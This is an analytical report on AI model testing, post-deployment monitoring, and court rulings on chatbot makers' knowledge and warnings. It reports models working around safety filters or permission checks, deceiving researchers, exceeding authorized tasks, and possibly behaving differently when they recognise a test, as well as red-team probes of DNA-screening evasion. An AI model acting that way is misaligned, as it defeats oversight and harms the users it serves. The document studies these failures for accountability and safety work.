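Capability tests measure what a model can do when its safeguards are off or greatly reduced. OpenAI uses them to decide whether a model has reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The tests can be inconclusive. After several days of evaluating a model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying the model had them.

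A high score also doesn't show how much harm would follow, because an untrained person may not know what to ask or may fail at the practical work. The most direct way to find out is a controlled study in which researchers randomly assign novices to two groups, give both internet access but only one the model, and compare how far each gets. The difference, often called "uplift", estimates what the model adds.

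Researchers could study over-reliance the same way. They could give volunteers the history of an imaginary patient with epilepsy and ask them to plan a change of medication, with or without a chatbot. That would give the developer an early estimate of how many people copy a bad schedule from the chatbot, though people may be less careful with an imaginary patient than with their own treatment.

The closest thing to a controlled study in Anthropic's biological testing was a small exercise on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought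 the task would have been impossible without the model. But these were trained scientists, and Anthropic reports no comparison team working without the model, so the participants' opinion is the only evidence of what the model added.

The red-teaming also found that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. This matters for patients because some of the model's dose figures were guesses. Most of this work used an early version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic thinks the faults may be worse in that version, but it saw some of them in the finished model too.

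### The risks and results in Anthropic's card

Anthropic names many kinds of misuse and tests for them in different ways. The biological and Firefox tests measure ability, so a higher score means more potential danger. Most of the others measure how often the model behaves safely without the extra filters the company adds in production. The figures after the ± signs are margins of error, in percentage points.

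| Misuse | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Difficult virology questions that include images | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 |
| Biological weapons | Two long planning tasks in virology | 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable |
| Cyberattacks | 250 attempts to exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser | 245 full successes |
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas | Single questions in seven languages | Harmless answers to 94.67% (± 0.73) through the API and 99.53% (± 0.08) in Anthropic's app |
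| Suicide and self-harm | Long conversations with a simulated user | Appropriate throughout in 60% (± 14) through the API and 94% (± 7) in the app |
| Malicious coding | 61 requests to a coding agent, ten times each | Refused 90.3% |
| Malicious computer use | 112 tasks, including surveillance and large-scale abuse | Refused 85.71% |
| Covert influence campaigns | A simulated campaign lasting several weeks on social media | Inconclusive, partly because the people it targeted were simulated |

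The Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal defenses, so the model's 245 successes out of 250 do not mean that it could break into almost any computer running Firefox. Anthropic decided to treat the model as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a known biological weapon, though it admitted that it was hard to be sure. The company therefore cannot easily deny knowing that this misuse is possible.

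An average score can also hide a model's weakness on a particular topic. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than its predecessor on single harmful questions through the API, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and the company says it grades strictly. But Sam Nelson's family alleges harm from this general kind of advice, given by ChatGPT, and a worried parent would learn little about that risk from an overall score near 95 percent.

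The patient who wants to take less lamotrigine doesn't fit any row of the table. Anthropic reports scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, but in the chapter on the model's capabilities. A developer that treats bad medical advice as a gap in ability rather than a kind of misuse may measure the average quality of the answers without counting the dangerous ones.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

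Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 tests and the model passes them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 10,000 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^10,000. To get a 95 percent upper bound, find the rate at which so clean a result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The bound is therefore about 3 failures in 10,000, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. If people have 100 million relevant conversations with the model each day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

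Unwanted behavior can be rare enough for tests to miss. Anthropic monitored its model's use inside the company and found that in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, 10,000 tests would have a 37 percent chance of missing the behavior.

Choosing the right topic helps much more than adding tests at random. In the invented example from the first section, one conversation in 100,000 was a request for help cutting down on a prescribed drug, and the model answered one in twenty of those requests dangerously. A tester who drew 10,000 conversations at random would have about one chance in 200 of seeing a dangerous answer. A tester who made only requests of this kind would need 59 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

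In a lawsuit, the patient could point out that so short a test would have cost the developer almost nothing.

### When tests do not resemble real use

The calculation assumes that the tests are like a random sample of the conversations the model will have and that the graders recognize every failure, but neither is quite true. Developers make many tests difficult on purpose, so a model can fail more often in testing than in use. The 60 percent score on suicide and self-harm therefore doesn't mean that 40 percent of real conversations on the subject go wrong.

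Other differences make the tests too reassuring. Attackers keep changing their approach until something works. Ordinary users raise problems that no tester imagined, and some return to the same problem for weeks. When tested through the API on single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, Anthropic's model gave a harmless answer 99.30 percent of the time, compared with its 60 percent score in long conversations. The tests differ in difficulty and grading, so length alone may not explain the gap, but a developer that had run only the single-message test would have had a much more favorable view of its model.

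Test results also depend on how the model is deployed. The score on long conversations rose from 60 to 94 percent in Anthropic's own app, where the model receives standing instructions about safety. An app maker that uses the API without similar instructions cannot count on the higher score. Anthropic encourages app makers to add their own safeguards where users may be in distress, but it cannot test products they have not built yet.

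Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on records of earlier use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misaligned behavior by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. This should work best for the people whose records the developer used. Programmers' exchanges with Codex at OpenAI probably differ from a frightened patient's conversations with ChatGPT.

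### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

If a question has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer, a tester who asks it once in a pass-or-fail test will almost certainly record a pass, just as for a question with no risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead studies each question's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. A tester can estimate this probability by asking the same question many times. For a specific answer, the tester can sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word.

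Much of the danger may come from a few questions that are unusually likely to get a dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities in a sample of questions rise predictably as the sample grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million questions will have a one-in-100 chance. The developer could then expect dangerous answers even if it had seen none in testing.

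In the experiments, such forecasts predicted when various behaviors would emerge, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts by a model to gain power. They worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as the researchers had tested. This improves on counting passes and weakens a developer's argument that nobody could have anticipated a failure absent from its tests. But with 10,000 test questions, a forecast would cover at most 10 million, a tenth of one day's conversations in the example above. The method also requires somebody to name the behavior in advance, and it can go wrong if the public asks different kinds of questions from the testers.

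To fix a rare failure, a developer also needs to see examples of it. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark published in November, compares ways of producing realistic examples of a chosen behavior. It measures how many times each method must run the model and how realistic and varied the examples are. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which runs the model until the behavior turns up often enough, then trains a copy on those examples so that it produces more. The baseline takes many runs when the behavior is very rare, because the developer has to find the first examples by running the original model repeatedly.

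### Models that recognize a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better, the results will overstate how well it behaves outside tests, and more tests of the same kind will not correct the error. In Anthropic's long test conversations, another Claude model played the user, and a capable model might learn to distinguish a simulated user from a real one.

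*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's system card, reports that the company's own evaluations found more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future versions to have this awareness in every test unless OpenAI changes course. This is a critic's forecast, and a model can notice a test without changing its answers. Still, a developer that has seen such signs has less reason to trust a test that finds no problems, and would find it hard to argue in court that the result was conclusive.

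### Weaknesses found late

Testing before release can show that a new version of a model lacks a safeguard that earlier versions had. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment for OpenAI. The testers got access on October 26, 2026, and sent preliminary findings four days later. In one test, they asked the model to help evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's separate blocking software switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them in pre-release testing. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, and released the model to the public on November 17.

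Every variant with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the blocking software would have stopped these requests in the public version. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter, because attackers may get around the software and trusted customers may use the model without it. The dates would matter in a lawsuit, because OpenAI had actual knowledge of the weakness in that variant by October 30, and an old test of GPT-6 Astra could not have replaced a new one.

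Developers build some tests only after something has gone wrong. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes a test that the company built after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model already in use, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time when OpenAI tested it without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

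That failure concerned the model's own conduct, not misuse by a customer, but the lesson applies to both. The failure happened 48 percent of the time, so ten attempts would almost certainly have revealed it to anyone who had thought of the test. After the incident, the company can hardly call that kind of failure unforeseeable. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months, and developers could base another test on each one.

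### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results can also stop a release. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

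A developer may release a model despite its dangerous abilities. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks but released it with stronger safeguards. A company can put filters around a model that has dangerous knowledge, but it is harder to compensate for one that doesn't follow its instructions, particularly if customers are supposed to let it work unsupervised.

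In a later lawsuit, an injured person could cite OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that such a precaution is practical, and OpenAI could cite it as proof of care. The decision is weaker evidence about failures that testing misses, because OpenAI could act only on problems its testers had found.

### How much a developer can know at release

Testing is best at showing that a kind of misuse is possible. If asking a model 59 simple questions would probably have produced a dangerous tapering schedule, a developer that never asked them may well have constructive knowledge of the danger. A model that answered all 59 safely could still produce a dangerous schedule later.

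Testing can show how often the model answers a certain kind of request dangerously, if the test requests resemble real ones. This is only part of the rate, which also depends on how many such requests users make. A developer has to get that number from records of use, which it doesn't have when releasing its first product.

No test before release can identify the particular user who will be harmed. For example, a developer might know in advance that its model sometimes describes withdrawal seizures as part of recovery, but it could learn that someone was having those seizures only after that person began writing to the model.

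## What can a developer see once the model is in use?

Once a model is in use, its developer can check what people ask and how the model answers if the conversations pass through the developer's computers and the developer keeps them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all monitor use and publish some of what they find.

### From an automated flag to a ban

Users send too many messages for staff to read, so software first selects which ones to review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for users who may be planning violence. Some programs look for blocked terms or copies of known files. Others, called classifiers, estimate whether a message breaks a particular rule.

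When the software flags something, a trained reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in the account's earlier behavior. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or refer the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the danger against set criteria. OpenAI bans users it concludes are planning violence, and it notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Banned users can appeal.

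OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), which covers violations of every kind, commits the company to less. Its team "may review flagged content", and the company may warn a user or limit an account instead of closing it. Flags, such as the 377 on Adam Raine's messages, therefore don't prove that anybody read the messages. Classifiers also sometimes underestimate how serious content is, which OpenAI says is the usual reason its software fails to block something it should have blocked.

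Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers breaches of any of its terms, including the rules on which countries it serves, so it isn't a count of dangerous people. The company received about 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3 percent of appeals. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher or lower, because most banned users never appealed and some innocent ones may have moved to another chatbot. Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose cases with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so 832 is not the full number of accounts banned for such activity.

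### Summaries of use that spare staff from reading chats

A classifier finds only what somebody has built it to find. To discover uses that nobody expected, Anthropic built a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe step by step:

1. A model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations whose topics are similar in meaning, even if the wording differs.
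3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information.

An analyst then sees a map of topics and can explore it without opening a chat. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio sorted 94 percent correctly. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

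Clio can reveal misuse that is invisible in any one conversation. It showed Anthropic a large group of chats in which users across many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but staff investigated, found a coordinated operation and banned the accounts. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It ran Clio after that release too, because it did not expect its testers to have thought of every risk.

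When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company does not automatically ban anyone because of a Clio group.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The study compared the classifiers' flags with another model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in those ratings.

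Clio could find people who are cutting down on a medicine if the sample is large enough. It is no use for finding a single extreme case, as its makers acknowledge. In the first section's invented example, one conversation in 100,000 was a request for help with cutting down, so a sample of 100,000 would contain about one, too few to form a group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. A sample of 10 million would contain about 100 such requests and cost about $4,900 at the same price per conversation. A developer could also select conversations about medicines first and group only those, as Anthropic did with conversations about politics before the 2024 US elections.

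### What the threat reports contain

Developers describe misuse in most detail in their threat reports, which cover criminals, propagandists and government agents whose accounts they have closed. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had ten cases, including a job scam that probably came from Cambodia. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that over the preceding year attackers had gone from using AI to work faster to deploying malicious software that uses a model while it runs.

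Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from dating fraud to weapons. In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Developers seldom get such direct evidence of what users do offline.

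A developer usually has to rely on what users type. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at young Indonesian men. Some of the people running it were open with the chatbot about their work, even giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Their messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

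AI may also be a small part of a larger operation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on a fake research center that Russian operatives ran in Latin America with some help from ChatGPT. Much of what the center published was apparently original work by local employees, who seem not to have known whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). A few weeks earlier, an investigation of AI-written social media posts had led to a fake think tank with a website full of copied academic work (OpenAI, 2026, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*).

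*챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026 about hundreds of questions on biological weapons and poisons that people had asked ChatGPT since the previous summer. Some of the answers were reportedly detailed enough for someone with a high-school education to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities.

The companies' reports are good evidence that they have actual knowledge of certain kinds of misuse, but don't show how often the misuse happens. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, and the reports leave out whatever the companies failed to notice.

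### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, released on October 27, 2025, estimates how many users show signs of a crisis.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
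| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The technology news site The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

To get the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had outside mental health experts check its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in real use. It warns that the figures may change substantially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable. In its April 2026 account of its monitoring, the company says it has become better at recognizing warning signs that build up over several conversations, but it gives no newer percentages.

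OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, but it did not give the starting rate. A starting rate of 10 percent would have fallen to 3.5 percent, and a starting rate of 1 percent to 0.35 percent. That difference is large when over a million people show signs of suicide risk each week. OpenAI also published scores on a set of more than 1,000 test conversations on these topics, where the share of satisfactory answers rose from 77 to 91 percent. But it chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the scores don't show how often answers are unsatisfactory in ordinary use.

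The estimates matter more to a court than the improvement, because they mean OpenAI has known since that October at the latest that conversations with possible signs of suicidal planning happen every week, and roughly how often.

### Why most flags for a rare danger are false

OpenAI's estimates and its police referrals both depend on software that looks for something rare. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 1 billion accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning violence. Its classifier catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. Reviewers read every flagged account and keep 80 percent of the true flags and 0.1 percent of the false ones.

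| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 | 999,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 100,000 |
| Kept by reviewers | 72 | about 100 |

The classifier is very accurate, yet only about one in 1,100 flagged accounts belongs to somebody planning violence. After review, 72 of the 172 accounts still flagged, or about 42 percent, belong to such people. The two steps together miss 28 of the 100 people planning violence.

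A reviewed flag is therefore much stronger evidence of what a company knew than a raw flag. A raw flag alone gives the company a reason to look at the account, but sending the police to someone's door because of it would be reckless. After review, most of the people still flagged in this example are innocent, but the danger is nearly as likely as not, which makes it much harder for the company to say that it didn't know.

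A company can't avoid the problem by leaving the flags unread. With 100,000 unread flags, it would know that about 90 were probably real without knowing which. Whether a reasonable company would have read them depends partly on the work involved. At ten minutes each, 100,000 flags would take nearly 17,000 hours, or a month's work for about 100 people. A stricter classifier that wrongly flagged only one account in a million would produce about 1,000 false flags, but it might catch only 60 of the 100 dangerous people, so reviewers would not see the other 40.

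Real reviewers would probably be less accurate than the ones in this example. The innocent people a classifier flags are often those who sound most dangerous, such as crime novelists, and a human reviewer can misjudge them too. Several hundred flags on one account are stronger evidence than one flag, but not several hundred times stronger, because a novelist can be flagged for the same reason in every chapter.

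Flags are much more reliable when the danger is more common. If one account in 1,000 belonged to someone with suicidal thoughts, and the classifier made errors at the same rates as before, it would flag 900,000 people correctly and about 100,000 wrongly, so nine flags in ten would be right. The company's difficulty would then be the number of people who need help. It couldn't have a reviewer study a million accounts, but it could have the chatbot offer a crisis line immediately, and a mistaken offer does little harm. A company would find it hard to justify ignoring a flag for suicide risk by arguing that such flags are usually false.

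False flags can also distort estimates of how common a problem is. If the true share of users planning suicide were 0.05 percent, and a classifier caught 90 percent of them but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 other users, it would flag about 0.145 percent of all users. That is nearly three times the true share and close to the figure OpenAI published. In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its estimate might be right, but outsiders can't check it without the error rates.

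OpenAI's figures on police referrals have the same gap. The company made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to compare them with, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. To judge the number, a reader would need to know how many accounts the software flagged, how many the reviewers read, and how many referrals turned out to be justified. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report could include those figures.

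### What the developer cannot see

Even in its own app, a developer can see a user's conversation but not what the user does afterwards. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. OpenAI saw these reports only because the user came back. By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding people who used several companies' models for one project, which leaves each developer able to see only part of the project.

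People also divide a project into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building spyware, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the task over smaller, separate sessions.

A developer sees less when people use its model through an API. The maker of the medication-reminder app knows that a particular patient has asked about lamotrigine every few days for three weeks. If the app sends each question without identifying the patient, the model's developer sees unconnected questions from one business customer. The developer could ask its customers to attach an anonymous code for each user, which would let it notice the pattern, but only the app's maker could contact the patient.

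Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their data. Anthropic leaves trusted organizations with such agreements out of Clio, even when it uses Clio for safety investigations. A hospital has good reasons to want these terms, but if its doctors keep getting bad tapering schedules, the developer can't find the pattern in its own records and depends on the hospital to report it.

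The account holder may not be the person using the model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Anthropic could read their requests, but it could have warned them only through Moonshot, which was hiding from it. In another case, criminals stole a business's API key, the password that gives its software access to Claude, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Because the account was in the business's name, anyone who checked only that name would have blamed the business for the attacks.

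When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer receives none of their conversations. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on a model installed on local computers. Anthropic could see the system being built and ban the subscriber, but the ban had no effect on the system. The local model's developer may have seen less than Anthropic did.

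Evidence from outside can fill some of the gap. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources among the ways the company finds misuse. Google has a security business that investigates break-ins, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that they had used AI, partly because their code included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, but it did not believe they had used its own model, Gemini. Clues like these may show that some model was involved, but not which developer should have prevented the misuse.

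### The privacy objection to wider monitoring

A developer could reduce some of these blind spots by keeping more data, linking more accounts and having staff read more chats. Many users would object to this, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to use people's prompts to prevent fraud, illegal activity or misuse, but few users will have thought about a stranger reading their conversations when they accepted the policy.

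When OpenAI explained that it might refer threats to the police, Futurism asked how the company was working out users' locations for emergency responders, and what would stop someone from posing as an innocent person and typing violent threats so that armed police raid that person's home. Review by staff does not solve the second problem, because the threats would look real. Also, if people with suicidal thoughts believe that a chatbot may report them, some will stop confiding in it, and the developer will lose the chance to direct them to help.

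Summaries like Clio's are much less intrusive, but they still carry some risk. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. They offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, however, and they acknowledge that some users may find the system invasive no matter how well it protects them. *CLIOPATRA* describes a way to extract private information from such summaries.

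The privacy objection is strongest against having people read chats in bulk and against calling the police on weak evidence. It is a poor excuse for not knowing how often people ask for help with a prescribed drug, because a developer can count those requests without learning who made them. If a hospital won't let the developer keep its data, the hospital could count the requests itself and share only the totals and any dangerous answers its doctors caught.

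## What have courts said about warnings to chatbot users?

People who sue chatbot makers often base their cases on the companies' own tests and records. Judges have let several of these suits continue, but those rulings don't establish that the companies broke the law. When a defendant asks for dismissal early in a case, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the defendant could be liable if they are. The two sides argue over the truth of the allegations later, after exchanging documents and questioning witnesses.

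### Character.AI as a product

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with "Characters" that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to it within a couple of months and attached to a Character from *Game of Thrones*. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed his troubles on social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the Character.

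Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims.

The defendants argued that the app was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, and one had refused to apply strict liability to the text of *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the app, hit someone. The fault there lay in the app, not in any idea it conveyed.

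The *Garcia* court made the same distinction. Garcia complained about what the Characters said and about the app's design, alleging that the app did not check users' ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had Characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. The court held that Character.AI was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

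That line between ideas and design is hard to apply to a chatbot because much of its design, such as a humanlike manner, shows only in its words. A missing age check is an exception, since it is separate from any conversation. If a chatbot gave an epilepsy patient a dangerous schedule for cutting down on lamotrigine, the developer would call the schedule an idea, while the patient would blame the model's training. A failure-to-warn claim may avoid some of this difficulty because it concerns what the company left out of the app.

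The defendants also relied on the First Amendment. The court agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and the court was "not prepared" to hold that they are speech at that stage. A company could still win this argument later in a case, with better evidence about how its model produces its answers.

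### Duty and warning in *Garcia*

In Florida, a person whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for others owes them a duty of care if the person can control the risk. The court found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test, because the complaint made many claims that the defendants knew of the dangers before releasing the app. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, notes that the test sets a low threshold and that other states use different standards. On Sayidali's reading, it covers the harms that might reasonably follow from offering minors a humanlike chatbot built to keep them engaged.

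The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not alleged that she restricted Sewell's use of technology or read software warnings. The court knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. It accepted as sufficient Garcia's allegation that she would have kept Sewell off the app and sought other help if she had known of its dangers. Proving this at trial would have been harder. Under Florida law, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the warning the company gave or already knew of the risk.

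Garcia was describing a warning to a parent. A 14-year-old who has fallen in love with a Character may well ignore a notice on the screen, but a mother who had already taken her son to a therapist and confiscated his phone seems much more likely to have acted on a warning.

### The claims against Google

The founders of Character Technologies had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google declined to release in 2021. The court said that Google would not be liable merely because the startup used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and had supplied computing hardware without which the app would not have existed. The court let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. A Google spokesperson strongly disagreed and told Law360 that Google "did not create,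 design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge. A bank that overlooks suspicious activity in a customer's account, for example, doesn't have actual knowledge of the customer's fraud. The court thought Garcia had alleged more than a failure to notice warning signs, because she claimed that Google's employees had studied the dangers of its models and warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to what the models write. The court said these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

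That inference is generous, because the warnings concerned Google's own model and predated the app. Knowing that humanlike chatbots can mislead people also falls short of knowing that another company's app endangers children. But the research would be useful evidence for a failure-to-warn claim even if it established only constructive knowledge.

The court dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether Garcia's allegations were true or whether a warning would have saved Sewell.

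### What OpenAI allegedly knew about GPT-4o

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His parents allege in their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that OpenAI knew of the danger from its preparations for releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, and from its records of his conversations.

They say that OpenAI moved the model's launch up to May 13, 2024, a day before an expected Google announcement, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Chief executive Sam Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red-teaming.

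The complaint also compares two test results. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5 percent in longer conversations, according to results OpenAI published in August 2025. The parents infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single questions before release, though it had designed the model for long conversations. The second score was published after Raine's death, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew of the weakness beforehand. It is better evidence of constructive knowledge, because one might expect a careful company to test its model the way people would use it.

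According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50 percent confidence and 23 with over 90 percent. The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The system had also stored the user's age. It gave a risk score of zero to the last photograph he sent, which showed his preparations. OpenAI could cite that score to argue that it had no warning of the final act, but the parents would answer that it had months of earlier flags.

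Adam's parents say that OpenAI should have warned about psychological dependency, harmful content, the limits of its safety features and the special dangers to vulnerable minors. They allege that such warnings would have made Adam more skeptical of ChatGPT and let his parents monitor or stop his use of it. Most of this information would have been useful to any parent, and OpenAI could have given it without reading any of Adam's messages.

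### The argument that Raine misused ChatGPT

*In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death* (Metz) reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the complaint, denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also says that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, and that he said people had ignored his cries for help. According to the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, OpenAI also argues that Raine violated its terms and conditions.

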